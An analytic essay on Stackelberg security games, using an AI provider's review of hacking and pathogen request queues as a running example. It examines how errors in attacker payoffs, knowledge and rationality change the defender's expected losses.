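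The usual defence of favourable tie-breaking is that the defender can move slightly off the tie. Bulinski and colleagues accept that in almost all games this gets the defender as close as it likes to the equilibrium payoff, but warn that a defender who stays very close to the tie is exposed to an attacker who chooses the other target at a tiny loss. An error in the payoffs has the same effect.

Assuming that the attacker breaks ties against the defender doesn't solve the problem either, because the assumption applies only when the attacker's payoffs are exactly equal. *Robust Solutions for Multi-Defender Stackelberg Security Games* (2022) makes this point about games with several defenders. With a single provider and a hacking coverage of 0.7499, there is no tie, yet a pathogen value of 2.002 is enough to make the attacker switch.

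### Deterrence without a margin

In Majumdar and Chavan's deterrence game, a defender who chooses to deter also has no safety margin. The attacker stays away once the discovery rate times the repair rate, mμ, reaches the threshold θ = vr/c_A. Spending beyond this threshold is wasted in the model, so the defender spends just enough for mμ to equal θ.

If the true threshold θ is k times the defender's estimate, the chance of a break-in is 1 − √(1/k). The attacker gets in 29 per cent of the time if θ is twice the estimate, and 50 per cent of the time if it is four times the estimate. The table applies this formula to Majumdar and Chavan's illustration, where the estimate of θ is 4, and compares the cheapest deterrence plan with the plan that has the lowest total cost.

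| True θ divided by estimate | Chance of a break-in, deterrence plan | Total cost, deterrence plan | Total cost, lowest-cost plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 3.43 | 3.03 |
| 1.1 | 5% | 3.64 | 3.18 |
| 1.5 | 18% | 4.28 | 3.63 |
| 2 | 29% | 4.78 | 3.99 |
| 4 | 50% | 5.74 | 4.66 |

The damage grows steadily with the error, rather than appearing all at once as in the two-queue game, because the attacker here adjusts its effort by degrees and has no second target to switch to. But a safety margin costs much more. To deter an attacker whose θ is 8, the defender would have to spend 6.30 instead of 3.43. That is more than the total cost of 4.78 it would bear if it planned for 4 and θ turned out to be 8, so with these figures the defender does better to accept the risk than to guard against a doubling.

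Moderate errors can combine to double θ. If the attacker's value and productivity are each 26 per cent higher than the defender thought and its cost is 21 per cent lower, θ is twice the estimate. All three can also change after the defender has made its plans. A more capable model makes a break-in more valuable, automated tools for writing jailbreaks let an attacker make more attempts with the same effort, and falling computing prices make each attempt cheaper. A single new tool could both raise productivity and lower cost. A defender who measured θ correctly when it set its budget may therefore be below the threshold a year later, even if it hasn't weakened its defences.

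### Where the payoffs come from

In physical security, modellers get the payoffs mostly from interviews. *Security Games with Interval Uncertainty* (Kiekintveld, Islam and Kreinovich, 2013) describes how they ask experts about the available guards, the weak points of each target and the motives of possible attackers. An expert can often say which of two targets a terrorist would find more attractive, but can seldom say by how much, which the calculation requires.

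The defender's own losses are a poor guide to what the attacker wants. Korzhyk and colleagues cite Bier's point that the cost of mounting an attack and its propaganda value may matter a great deal to the attacker and hardly at all to the defender. They also cite studies that found that terrorist groups differ in their objectives. An AI provider has the same difficulty, since it can estimate the damage from a successful pathogen request without learning how many people want to make such a request, or how badly.

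Outsiders can seldom check the values assigned to targets in real security games. Krever, Černý and colleagues (2025) report in *GUARD* that these values remain largely inaccessible to the people who develop the algorithms. Researchers can reconstruct a patrol route from a map, but not how much an agency values each stop. Krever and colleagues therefore built a set of test games from public data. One uses data from tracking collars on six elephants in a national park in Cameroon to place the targets that poachers would seek. Another covers 23,607 pieces of infrastructure in and around New York City and uses census counts to help set the value of attacking each.

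Many researchers had been testing their methods on random payoffs rather than payoffs based on public data, and Krever and colleagues prove that random payoffs make the defender's results look too good. They draw each side's payoffs independently and let each guard cover one of several groups of targets. When the groups are many and similar in size, even a single guard keeps the defender's expected loss to the order of 1/√T, where T is the number of targets. This is probably because many random targets nearly always include one that the attacker values highly and the defender barely cares about, so the defender can steer the attack there, but real games seldom have such a target. Public data make the layout of a game more realistic, but a payoff based on a census count is still the modeller's guess at what an attacker wants.

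A defender with good records of past attacks could instead infer the payoffs from behaviour.

### Paying for a margin

Kiekintveld and colleagues let the expert give a range for each of the attacker's payoffs instead of a single number. The defender then chooses the schedule with the best worst-case result across all combinations of payoffs in those ranges. Each result is an average over the defender's own random draws, so the worst case is taken only over the attacker's payoffs.

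Suppose the provider believes that an unreviewed hacking request is worth between 5 and 7 to the attacker and an unreviewed pathogen request between 1 and 3. The attacker can then expect at least 5(1 − c) from hacking and at most 3c from the pathogen queue. If the first amount is larger, which is true for any c below 0.625, the attacker will choose hacking wherever in the ranges the true values lie. The provider therefore sets c, its coverage of hacking requests, just below 0.625 and expects to lose 1.5, which is 0.5 more than it would lose without the uncertainty. Wider ranges increase the loss, and once the top of the pathogen range passes 12.5, the provider does best with the maximin plan.

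The same reasoning gives a fast algorithm for many targets. It picks a level of loss and checks whether the defender has enough guards to keep losses to that level. Each target needs enough coverage either to limit the loss from an attack there to that level, or to ensure that no payoffs in the ranges would make it the attacker's best choice. The algorithm adds up the least coverage that does this, compares the sum with the number of guards, and then tries a higher or lower level. Its running time grows roughly with the square of the number of targets. Bayesian games are much harder to solve, and Kiekintveld and colleagues argue that experts also find ranges easier to supply than probabilities. But the guarantee holds only if the true payoffs fall within the ranges. If an expert gives a range of 1 to 3 and the true value is 4, the provider loses 6.25.

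*Robust Stackelberg Equilibria* (Gan, Han and colleagues, 2023) assumes that the attacker may choose any target whose expected payoff is within δ of the best, and that among these it picks the one that hurts the defender most. This can account for payoff errors without modelling each payoff separately. If no expected payoff is off by more than e, the attacker's true best target is within 2e of the best in the defender's estimate. The tolerance δ also covers an attacker who misjudges the coverage or makes a mistake, because the model doesn't depend on why the attacker departed from the prediction.

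In the two-queue game, the provider needs hacking to beat the pathogen queue by δ:

6(1 − c) − 2c = δ, so c = (6 − δ)/8.

The expected loss is then 4(1 − c) = 1 + δ/2. A tolerance of 0.4 gives the coverage of 0.70 and the loss of 1.2 in the earlier table. Gan and colleagues prove that in any game the defender's payoff falls as δ grows, starting no higher than the strong Stackelberg value and never going below the maximin value. They also bound how quickly it falls, using the inducibility gap, Δ, which is the largest margin by which the defender can make the attacker prefer any given action to the others. In the two-queue game Δ is 2, because even with no review of the pathogen queue and constant review of hacking, the pathogen request is only 2 better for the attacker. If δ is smaller than Δ, and all payoffs are on a scale from 0 to 1, robustness lowers the defender's payoff by at most δ/Δ,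 which is a weak guarantee when Δ is small. For the provider with a tolerance of 0.4, the bound allows an extra loss of 2 in the game's original units, ten times the actual increase of 0.2.

Gan and colleagues construct a game in which the simpler equilibrium and maximin plans both do worse than the robust plan by at least a quarter of the payoff scale. They also prove that finding a nearly optimal robust plan is NP-hard in general, so no known method is fast on every large game. The difficulty depends on the number of actions the attacker can take, so it wouldn't matter for a provider with a handful of queues. Many security games are easier still to solve, and Kiekintveld and colleagues treat an earlier model of near-best responses as a special case of their ranges.

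Simulations in *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (2019) give some idea of how much a defender typically loses by requiring the intended action to be better for the attacker by some margin. In these games, attackers pretend to be of another type, and their payoffs lie between −1 and 1. A margin of 0.001 caused the defender no measurable loss. A margin of 0.01 left it with 97 or 98 per cent of what it would get with favourable tie-breaking, and a margin of 0.1 left it with between 61 and 79 per cent. Small margins therefore cause little loss, but a defender whose payoff estimates are off by 5 or 10 per cent of the scale needs a margin large enough to cause a substantial one.

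### When the defender cannot move off the tie

All of these margins assume that the defender can lower the coverage of one target without disturbing the others. Often it can't. An air marshal on a round trip protects both flights, and a patrol boat passes every pier on its route. Guo and colleagues give an example with a single patrol, which can either visit targets 1, 2 and 3 together or go to target 4:

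| Target | Attacker, no patrol | Attacker, patrol present | Defender, no patrol | Defender, patrol present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | −2 | 0 | 100 |
| 3 | 3 | −3 | −2 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | −8 | −3 | 30 |

If the patrol spends half its time on each route, the attacker expects 0 from each of the first three targets and −2 from the fourth. The strong Stackelberg equilibrium assumes that the attacker chooses target 2, where the defender expects to gain 50. But the attacker's expected payoff from target 2 is always twice its payoff from target 1 and two-thirds of its payoff from target 3. Of these three targets, the attacker therefore prefers target 3 when the payoffs are positive and target 1 when they are negative, so no schedule makes it strictly prefer target 2. Near the half-and-half schedule, the defender can count on a payoff of only about 0.

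Guo and colleagues propose choosing the best result the defender can bring about without relying on a favourable tie. Here the patrol should spend slightly more than 9/14 of its time on the first route. The attacker then strictly prefers target 4, and the defender's expected payoff is about 8.8. This solution, called the inducible Stackelberg equilibrium, always exists, and on their large test games it took almost the same time to compute as the ordinary Stackelberg equilibrium.

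The paper also reports simulations of ten settings with 400 to 800 targets and three or five guards, with 50 random games for each. In 18 to 38 per cent of the games, the defender's payoff in the standard equilibrium was higher than the defender could actually bring about. In 4 to 14 per cent, a different schedule would have guaranteed the defender more. These rates may not carry over to real deployments because the payoffs were random, but the problem comes from the shape of the patrol routes, which is realistic. It disappears when a guard may skip any part of a route and the target under attack has some coverage.

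The two-queue game meets both conditions. A provider whose reviewers read an account's whole history might not meet them, because one review then covers every kind of request the account has made. The inducible equilibrium deals only with ties. It identifies which attack the defender can induce, but the defender must decide separately how much margin it needs against payoff errors.

### When payoff errors do little harm

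For the two queues, it is possible to say exactly how much a wrong prediction costs. Let h and w be the attacker's gains from unreviewed hacking and pathogen requests. At the tie, the provider's losses from the two kinds of attack differ by

(10h − 4w)/(h + w).

If the attacker gains h = 6 from hacking and w = 2 from pathogen work, a switch from hacking to pathogen work raises the provider's loss by 6.5. The increase is 0 when w is 2.5 times h, which matches the ratio of the provider's own losses, 10 from pathogen work and 4 from hacking. An attacker with those values wants to hurt the provider as much as possible, and a small error in its payoffs may change which queue it picks but not what the provider loses. Near that ratio, the increase is small. If the attacker gains 4.5 from hacking and 10 from pathogen work, a switch raises the provider's loss only from 2.76, the equilibrium value,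 to 3.10.

Payoff errors therefore matter little when the attacker and defender value the outcomes in nearly opposite ways, but opposite rankings alone are not enough. An attacker who gains 5 from hacking and 6 from pathogen work prefers the request the provider fears more, yet the provider's losses at the tie still differ, at 2.18 and 4.55. Bulinski and colleagues note that every strong Stackelberg equilibrium of a zero-sum game is stable.

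The provider also gains little from a prediction in these cases. Knowing what an attacker wants is most useful when the attacker's aims differ from what the defender fears, and mistakes about those aims also do the most harm then.

A zero-sum defence can still depend on other guesses about the attacker. Kouam and Rass (2026), in *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Stealthy Intrusion Defense against MDP-Based Attackers*, study an attacker already inside a computer network, trying to reach a valuable machine before detectors catch it. The attacker's payoff is its chance of getting there, which the defender tries to minimise. The defender doesn't know where the attacker believes the detectors are. The Stackelberg plan assumes that the attacker knows where they are. The alternative plan assumes that the attacker's beliefs follow a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way of assigning probabilities to different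 sets of beliefs, and minimises its average chance of success.

In one small example, the attacker can take either of two short routes, each of which succeeds with probability 0.80 if no detector is on it, or a long route that succeeds with probability 0.35. The defender has one detector. An attacker who sees the detector takes an open short route and succeeds with probability 0.80. If the attacker instead thinks that all four possible detector positions are equally likely and takes the first short route, it succeeds with an average probability of 0.60 when the detector is placed at random among them. A defender who knew which route the attacker would take could put the detector there and stop the attacker every time.

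Kouam and Rass then compare the plans on three larger networks. When the attacker's beliefs follow the assumed distribution, the Stackelberg plan does worse than the Dirichlet plan on the networks of an industrial robot arm and a deliberately vulnerable web application. On the network of a warehouse robot, where a few machines lie on most of the routes, the plans are identical. The Dirichlet plan always does at least as well on average under the distribution it was built for, and Kouam and Rass assume that the defender knows this distribution because it planted the misleading clues itself. If the clues fail, the Dirichlet plan has no guarantee. The Stackelberg plan limits the attacker's chance of success on every route through the network, so its limit holds whatever the attacker believes or wants.

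## Errors in what the attacker is assumed to know

The thief in the two-queue example knows that the reviewer spends 75 per cent of days on hacking requests, but not which queue the reviewer is checking this morning. Real attackers may know less or more. Some have never looked at the schedule, and others can find out which queue the reviewer is checking before they act.

Modellers often defend the assumption as cautious. Kim and colleagues call it "a conservative design principle", reasoning that an auditing policy that works when part of it leaks will probably work in milder conditions. Mutzari and colleagues, who plan a city's defence against attacking drones, doubt that anyone could learn their defender's whole strategy by watching, because it includes responses to situations that may never arise before an attack. They still assume full knowledge, arguing that a defence that relies on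 limits the attacker doesn't have can fail badly. A defence that overestimates the attacker may be less effective than it could be, they say, but the damage "will not exceed model expectations".

### When ignorance makes an attacker more dangerous

This argument is correct for zero-sum games. The best choice for a fully informed attacker is also the worst for the defender, so an attacker with poorer information can't make the defender worse off. If the attacker's gains matched the provider's losses of 4 and 10, the equilibrium plan would be the maximin plan, with an expected loss of 2.86 from either queue. An attacker who misjudged the coverage, or never looked at it, couldn't cause a larger expected loss.

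The thief, by contrast, gains 6 from hacking and 2 from pathogen work. The provider expects to lose only 1 because it assumes the thief will study the schedule and conclude that hacking is still worth trying. A thief who has merely heard that hacking requests get most of the attention might guess that their coverage is 80 per cent. That thief would expect to gain 1.2 from a hacking request and 1.6 from a pathogen request, and so would send the pathogen request, raising the provider's expected loss to 7.5.

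*Security Games with Limited Surveillance*, by An, Kempe and colleagues, studies attackers who watch the defender a fixed number of times, update their beliefs by Bayes' rule and then strike. If there are two queues and the attacker starts out considering every level of coverage equally likely, then after seeing the reviewer on the hacking queue on k of n days, the attacker estimates the hacking coverage as (k + 1)/(n + 2). The thief sends a pathogen request if this estimate is above 0.75, as it is, for example, when the reviewer is on the hacking queue three days out of three. The table applies this rule to two schedules, assuming that the thief chooses hacking when the two requests look equally good.

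| Days watched | Chance of a pathogen request at c = 0.70 | Provider's loss at c = 0.70 | Provider's loss at c = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.20 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 34% | 3.19 | 3.74 |
| 10 | 15% | 2.07 | 2.59 |
| 20 | 24% | 2.58 | 3.70 |
| 100 | 11% | 1.86 | 4.00 |
| Knows c exactly | 0 | 1.20 | 1.00 |

The model correctly predicts the loss from a thief who knows nothing and from one who knows everything, but a thief who has watched for 3, 10, 20 or 100 days causes the provider a larger loss. Even three days of watching raise the loss above the 2.86 that the maximin plan guarantees. A very long period of watching brings the loss back down if coverage is 0.70, but at 0.75 the loss approaches 4.25 because the thief's estimates keep falling on both sides of the tie. A partial leak therefore does more harm here than either a full leak or none, which undermines the inference that Kim and colleagues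 draw from partial leaks to milder conditions.

The loss rises between 10 and 20 days because an attacker with few observations can form only a limited set of estimates. An and colleagues show that this can affect the defender's loss even in a zero-sum game. In their example, one guard protects two targets worth 1 and 0.99, and the defender knows how often the attacker will look. The defender loses 0.497 on average to an attacker who looks once and 0.469 to one who looks twice, so the second look leaves the attacker worse off. Neither attacker does better than a fully informed one would, as the zero-sum guarantee requires.

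Mutzari and colleagues set the defender's losses in their synthetic-data experiments by randomly perturbing the attacker's gains, so the two sides' aims were close to opposite and the claim about damage was probably close to true. But they chose a non-zero-sum model because an attacker may care most about infrastructure while the defender cares most about casualties, and the claim can then be false. They also warn that treating such a conflict as zero-sum could lead to more damage than the zero-sum model predicts. This is right if that model uses the attacker's payoffs, but if it uses the defender's losses, the predicted loss is an upper limit, like the provider's 2.86.

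### The same schedule, a different result

Korzhyk and colleagues give a more careful reason not to worry about what the attacker can see. If the attacker sees nothing, the two sides in effect move at the same time, and the usual solution is a Nash equilibrium, in which each side's strategy is a best response to the other's. They prove that every strong Stackelberg equilibrium strategy for the defender is also its strategy in some Nash equilibrium, provided that the attacker strikes only one target and that any guard who can cover a group of targets can also cover just part of it. They also prove that a defender strategy from one Nash equilibrium and an attacker strategy from another still form an equilibrium. A defender who meets the conditions can therefore use a strong Stackelberg strategy without first finding out whether the attacker is watching.

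The theorem doesn't promise that the defender will get the same result. In the two-queue game the Nash coverage is also 0.75, but the Nash attacker doesn't always choose hacking. If it did, the provider would do better to keep the reviewer on the hacking queue permanently, and the attacker would then prefer pathogen work. For the pair of strategies to be stable, the attacker has to choose hacking with a probability a that leaves the provider no reason to move the reviewer either way:

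4a = 10(1 − a), so a = 5/7.

The provider's expected loss is 5/7 × 1 + 2/7 × 7.5 = 2.86, compared with 1 against an attacker who sees the schedule. Korzhyk and colleagues also consider a defender who assigns probability p to the attacker being able to see the schedule, and show that the Stackelberg plan is still an equilibrium strategy under the same conditions. The provider's expected loss is then p + 2.86(1 − p), or 1.93 when p is 0.5.

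The maximin plan guarantees the same loss of 2.86, so if the thief can't see the schedule, the provider gains nothing in equilibrium from knowing that it faces a thief. At a coverage of 0.75, it still risks a loss of 7.5 if the thief chooses pathogen work more often than in equilibrium. The Nash attacker also needs to know the provider's losses, since the fraction 5/7 is calculated from those losses, 10 and 4. Korzhyk and colleagues consider such an attacker harder to justify than one who observes the coverage, and they don't argue that a defender should always play a Nash strategy when the sides move simultaneously.

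Maximin can do worse than Nash. In another of their games, the attacker prefers target 1 whatever the coverage. Under the maximin plan, the defender guards target 2, where it has more to lose, and gets −1 when the attacker strikes target 1. Under both the Stackelberg and Nash plans, the defender guards target 1 and gets 0.

The theorem can fail when a guard can't cover just some of the targets in a group. Korzhyk and colleagues give the example of a single guard who can watch either targets 1 and 2 or targets 3 and 4. The attacker never wants to attack targets 3 or 4. An attack on target 1 gives the defender 10 if the target is guarded and 9 if it isn't, while an attack on target 2 gives −2 if guarded and −3 if not. If the guard always watches targets 1 and 2, the attacker prefers target 2 and the defender gets −2. The Stackelberg plan sends the guard to targets 3 and 4 half the time, even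 though nobody will attack them, because this makes target 1 as attractive to the attacker as target 2. If the attacker breaks the tie in the defender's favour, the defender gets 9.5 on average.

The plan makes sense only if the attacker notices that the guard is often away. An attacker who assumes the guard always watches the first pair will strike target 2, and the defender will get −2.5, which is worse than if it had not tried to steer the attacker. To see how common such conflicts are, Korzhyk and colleagues generated random games with ten targets. When guards had to cover whole groups and the attacker could strike only one target, fewer than 6 per cent of games had a Stackelberg plan that was not also a Nash strategy. The conflict was much more common when the attacker could strike several targets.

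### Commitments that attackers can't quite see

An attacker who sees the schedule imperfectly also has a reason to doubt it. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, argues that even slight noise in what the second player observes removes the advantage of moving first. In An and Tambe's two-by-two game, for example, the leader gets 3 if both sides move at once and 4 if it visibly commits to the bottom row, because the follower then plays the right column. Suppose the follower sees the leader's row correctly 99 times in 100 and expects the bottom row. If it sees the top row, it will attribute this to noise and still play the right column, so the leader can switch to the top row and get 5. A follower who foresees this won't expect the bottom row, so the only equilibrium without randomisation gives the leader 3.

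In *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, van Damme and Hurkens (1997) reply that Bagwell's conclusion depends on ruling out randomised strategies. If players can randomise, his game always has an equilibrium close to the Stackelberg one when the noise is small. Experienced players in the laboratory test *Perfect versus imperfect observability* also didn't behave as Bagwell predicted. In *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous*, Pelosse (2024) finds that commitment can keep its full value in a contest where the second player spends resources to observe the first more precisely. A little noise therefore probably doesn't destroy the value of commitment.

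An AI provider would still face the temptation in Bagwell's argument. Once the 75 per cent schedule has steered the thief towards hacking, the provider could quietly move its reviewer to the hacking queue full time and cut its loss from 1 to 0. A thief who can't check the schedule has reason to suspect this and may try the pathogen queue. Checking is harder than it is with airport police, whose checkpoints are on public roads, because a provider's reviewers work out of sight. To benefit from commitment, the provider would need to make its schedule credible, for example by publishing enforcement figures that an outside auditor has checked.

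### How long attackers watch

An, Kempe and colleagues measured how much a defender loses by assuming the attacker has full knowledge when it has made only a few observations. They used random games with five targets, one guard and payoffs between −100 and 100. Compared with the best plan for the attacker's actual number of observations, the full-knowledge plan lowered the defender's payoff by 49.3 when the attacker had made one observation and by 26.2 when it had made ten. The best plans against poorly informed attackers put more protection on the most valuable targets, because an attacker who expects roughly even coverage tends to attack those targets.

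But underestimating the attacker can be worse. A defender who planned for one observation when the attacker made ten lost 41.0, while a defender who made the opposite mistake lost 21.3. This supports a weaker kind of caution, that of assuming somewhat more surveillance than seems likely. In all of these comparisons, the defender knows what the attacker believed before it started watching, which a real defender would also have to guess.

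Attackers can also choose when to stop watching. *Security Games with Surveillance Cost and Optimal Timing of Attack Execution* subtracts a fixed cost from the attacker's payoff for each observation. Each new observation changes the attacker's beliefs less than the one before, so at some point the attacker stops watching and attacks. If a day of watching costs the thief 0.1, the paper's formula gives a limit of 58 days in the two-queue game. A thief who watches at all will therefore act on an uncertain estimate, like the thieves in the middle rows of the table. In the paper's simulations, the full-knowledge plan did worse than a plan for a fixed number of observations, and a plan that allowed for the attacker's stopping decision did best.

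There is much less evidence about real surveillance. Both papers by An and colleagues cite the security expert Southers for the claim that terrorists watch their targets, and add that attackers may limit their visits for fear that security forces will notice them. In the earlier paper's airport example, the attacker watches for 20 days, but that number is illustrative. Korzhyk and colleagues cite studies of how terrorists plan attacks and a terrorist manual that shows how much planners learn from public sources. This is good evidence that some attackers do research, but it doesn't show that they can estimate coverage to within a few percentage points, as the model requires.

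An attacker needs about 340 independent observations to tell a coverage of 0.70 from one of 0.75 with reasonable confidence (a gap of about two standard errors). At one airport visit a day, that would take about 11 months.

### People who never look and people who can test

Some people who misuse an AI model never study its safeguards. A person who types a single harmful request on impulse doesn't respond to the review schedule, so the provider is better off using a forecast from past logs than a game. If every misuser were a thief who always tried hacking, the provider could review the hacking queue full time and lose nothing.

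Someone with a script and many accounts could make 340 observations of a service in an afternoon, provided that each request revealed whether a reviewer was watching. At a coverage of 0.70, the reviewer would catch about 240 test requests in the hacking queue. What the attacker loses by testing therefore depends on what the provider does to the accounts it catches. How much the attacker learns also depends on when the provider responds. A filter that refuses bad requests immediately shows the attacker the result of every test, while a reviewer who closes accounts a week later reveals much less but lets some requests through in the meantime.

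A person who downloads a model can test its built-in safeguards as often as they like without the developer seeing the attempts. If a hosted service runs the same model, an attack that works on the downloaded copy may work there too. The attacker still wouldn't know the reviewer's schedule for the hosted service, but would need fewer risky requests to find a prompt that works.

### When the attacker knows today's draw

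Police patrols are often visible, so an attacker may know where they are as well as how often they come. Vorobeychik, An and Tambe, in *Infinite Horizon Adversarial Patrolling on Networks*, point out that attackers in many real situations can observe the defender's current location and exploit it. With two queues, an attacker who knows where the reviewer is simply uses the other one. If the reviewer is on the hacking queue with probability c, the provider's expected loss is

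10c + 4(1 − c) = 4 + 6c.

If the attacker can see the draw, the provider's expected loss is 8.5 at the equilibrium coverage of 0.75 and 5.71 at the maximin coverage of 2/7. The second figure is twice the maximin plan's guaranteed limit, which holds only if the draw stays secret. Randomising no longer helps, and the provider does best to keep its reviewer on the pathogen queue permanently and lose 4. The "fully informed" attacker of the Stackelberg model is therefore not the strongest attacker the provider could face.

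An, Kempe and colleagues leave out the possibility that an attacker sees the day's checkpoints and strikes at once, because an attack on an airport takes too much preparation. Sending a request to a language model takes seconds. If the reviewer stays on one queue all day, a thief can send a test request from a throwaway account in the morning and, if it gets through, send the real requests in the afternoon. The provider can prevent this by making a new random draw for every request, so that the result of one test doesn't help the thief predict whether the next request will be reviewed.

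Mutzari and colleagues accept that an attacker who knew where the defending drones were would do more damage than their model allows for. They suggest that a defender worried about this should put more effort into keeping the locations secret.

### Kerckhoffs's principle

In 1883, the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy gets hold of the system. Only the key, which its users can easily change, has to stay secret. Claude Shannon later put this as "the enemy knows the system". The principle is useful because designs tend to leak and are slow to replace. Mutzari and colleagues list several ways attackers could learn about a city's drone defence. They might break into the city's computers, capture a drone, or get information from the manufacturer's employees. If they know which algorithm the city uses, they may be able to compute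 the defence plan themselves.

In a security game, the odds are part of the system and the day's draw is the key, so Kerckhoffs's principle calls for a plan that works even if the attacker knows the odds. The provider's maximin plan meets this standard because its expected loss is 2.86 whether or not the attacker knows them. The 75 per cent plan has an expected loss of 1 only if the attacker knows the odds or guesses well enough to choose hacking. Kerckhoffs's principle doesn't justify relying on the attacker's knowledge in this way.

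Secrecy is still useful. The draw must stay secret, or the randomisation is worthless. In a zero-sum game, a defender who follows the equilibrium plan can hide the odds without risk, and may gain if the attacker guesses them wrong. Hiding the exact rules of a filter forces attackers to spend time and accounts on testing, which gives the provider more chances to notice them. But a provider that depends on this secrecy should expect to lose it eventually, and will lose it all at once if someone publishes the rules.

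When the attacker's and defender's aims aren't directly opposed, secrecy can hurt the defender. A provider that reviews its hacking queue 70 per cent of the time loses 1.2 to a thief who knows this and 3.19 to one who has watched for three days, so it would do better to publish its schedule, if the thief would believe it. But a group seeking help with pathogens would also learn from the announcement that the pathogen queue goes unreviewed 70 per cent of the time.

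## Attackers who do not choose their best option

A thief can know the review schedule exactly, value both kinds of request just as the provider believes, and still pick the one that is worse for the thief. People misread numbers, act on habit or settle for the first option that looks good enough. Such a mistake can hurt the provider, as a misjudged schedule can, because the two sides' aims aren't directly opposed. At a coverage just under 0.75, a thief who sends a pathogen request by mistake gives up almost nothing, but the provider's expected loss rises from about 1 to about 7.5.

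An irrational attacker can do more damage than a rational one because the standard plan in a security game puts the least protection on targets that a rational attacker has little reason to strike. In games with many targets, some of these get no protection at all.

### A formula for imperfect choice

Quantal response is a model of imperfect choice in which people pick better options more often, but not always. If U(t) is the attacker's expected payoff from target t, the probability that the attacker chooses t is

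q(t) = exp(λU(t)) / [exp(λU(1)) + … + exp(λU(n))].

The parameter λ measures how closely the attacker's choices follow payoffs. At λ = 0 the attacker picks at random, and as λ grows the attacker comes closer to always choosing the best response. A value of λ can be interpreted only relative to the scale of the payoffs, because doubling every payoff has the same effect as doubling λ.

In the two-queue game, hacking is better for the thief than pathogen work by 6(1 − c) − 2c = 6 − 8c, so the chance of a pathogen request is

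1 / [1 + exp(λ(6 − 8c))].

At c = 0.75 the exponent is zero for every λ, so the thief sends each kind of request half the time. The provider then expects to lose 4.25, compared with 2.86 under the maximin plan. This is true even of a thief who almost never makes a mistake when the options really differ.

| λ | Best hacking coverage | Loss at best coverage | Loss at c = 0.50 | Loss at c = 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
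| 0 (random) | 0 | 2.00 | 3.50 | 4.10 |
| 0.25 | 0.29 | 2.86 | 3.13 | 3.96 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 2.36 | 2.36 | 3.53 |
| 2 | 0.57 | 1.93 | 2.05 | 3.00 |
| 5 | 0.65 | 1.49 | 2.00 | 1.89 |
| Always best response | 0.75 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 1.20 |

A coverage of 0.70 protected against small errors in the payoffs with little added loss, but it does worse than maximin against a thief with λ = 1. Against this thief, the provider should review hacking about half the time, which gives an expected loss of 2.36.

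The most damaging thief in the table falls between the random one and the perfect one, with λ at about 0.25. The provider's best response to this thief is the maximin plan, which loses 2.86. A provider that wants the best guarantee across all values of λ therefore chooses the maximin plan, even if it is sure that quantal response is the right model.

### Pirates and doors

*Robust solutions to Stackelberg games* (Pita, Jain and colleagues, 2010) tested the standard plan on people after it had been in use at Los Angeles airport for about three years. In the main experiment, 178 engineering students played thieves who had to choose one of eight doors, three of them guarded by pirates. Each door had its own reward for success and penalty for capture, measured in points. The students started with $8 and won or lost 15 cents per point. Before choosing, they saw no information about the guarding,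 5 earlier rounds of it, 20 earlier rounds, or the exact odds that each door was guarded.

Pita and colleagues compared the standard plan with their own method, COBRA, which makes two corrections. The first is a tolerance, ε. Like the δ in Gan and colleagues' robust equilibrium, it makes the defender prepare for the most harmful of the attacker's near-best choices. The second correction is for anchoring. People who know little about a set of possibilities tend to treat them as equally likely and are slow to give up that assumption. COBRA therefore models the attacker's estimate as a mixture, with weight α on equal odds and weight 1 − α on the true odds.

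With two queues, an anchored thief believes that hacking coverage is 0.5α + (1 − α)c. If α is more than 0.5, this belief never reaches 0.75, so the thief always tries hacking. The provider could then review hacking full time and lose nothing, but it would lose 10 with the same plan if the thief actually knew the schedule.

In the first of the four games, when the students could see the exact odds, the standard plan earned the defender an average of −2.19, while one version of COBRA earned −0.33. Only 12.5 per cent of the students picked a door that was as good for the defender as predicted under the standard plan. Maximin, which ignores the students' payoffs, guaranteed at least −1.63, so it would have served the defender better than the standard plan, which assumes that students respond perfectly to their payoffs.

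COBRA did not always beat the standard plan. In the third game, when students knew the odds, the standard plan did significantly better than every alternative. COBRA scored slightly higher (−1.35 against −1.5) only after Pita and colleagues changed α to 0.5 and recruited 40 more people. In theory, α should have been 0 for students who knew the odds, yet intermediate values worked best in three of the four games. Pita and colleagues suggest that people struggle with complicated schedules even when they can see them. That may be right, but then α no longer measures what the attacker doesn't know, and a defender would have to find its value by testing.

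### What people did with eight equal options

*Improving resource allocation strategies against human adversaries in security games* (Yang, Kiekintveld and colleagues, 2013) extended a 2011 conference paper that had brought quantal response into this contest. The researchers recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, to play a similar game with eight gates and three guards. The workers saw every gate's reward, penalty and coverage. The experiment covered seven sets of payoffs and ten defence plans, with 80 to 91 people for each combination. The plans based on quantal response used a λ of either 0.76, estimated from the earlier pirate data, or 0.55, from a separate group of Turk workers.

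The second set of payoffs shows what goes wrong with the standard plan. The plan made all eight gates worth about 1 to the attacker and was based on the assumption that the attacker would choose gate 2, where the defender could expect 5.8. Eleven per cent of the workers chose gate 2. Gates 8 and 6 had no guard and offered the attacker a certain gain of 1. Twenty-seven per cent chose gate 8, and 8 per cent chose gate 6, where an attack meant a loss of 6 for the defender. The defender averaged about −0.2 instead of 5.8.

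Yang and colleagues publish the coverage and the workers' choices for every plan, which is enough to calculate averages over all seven sets. The last column shows how each plan would have done if every worker had attacked the gate that was worst for the defender.

| Plan | Defender's average payoff against the workers | Average payoff at the worst gate |
|---|---|---|
| Standard (perfect attacker) | −1.2 | −5.3 |
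| Quantal response, λ = 0.55 | −0.2 | −3.6 |
| Maximin | −1.1 | −1.3 |

The standard plan and maximin did about equally well, although only the standard plan uses the attacker's payoffs. Each was clearly ahead in two of the seven sets, and they were close in the other three. So in these games, knowing the attacker's payoffs did not help a defender who assumed that the attacker would make no mistakes. A defender whose plan allowed for mistakes gained about 0.9 a game from knowing them. This is consistent with statistical tests by Yang and colleagues, in which their quantal response plans significantly outperformed maximin in all seven sets and the standard plan in six.

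Quantal response's advantage over maximin depends on attackers behaving roughly like the workers. Based on the table, it stays ahead as long as fewer than about 28 per cent of attackers go straight for the worst gate.

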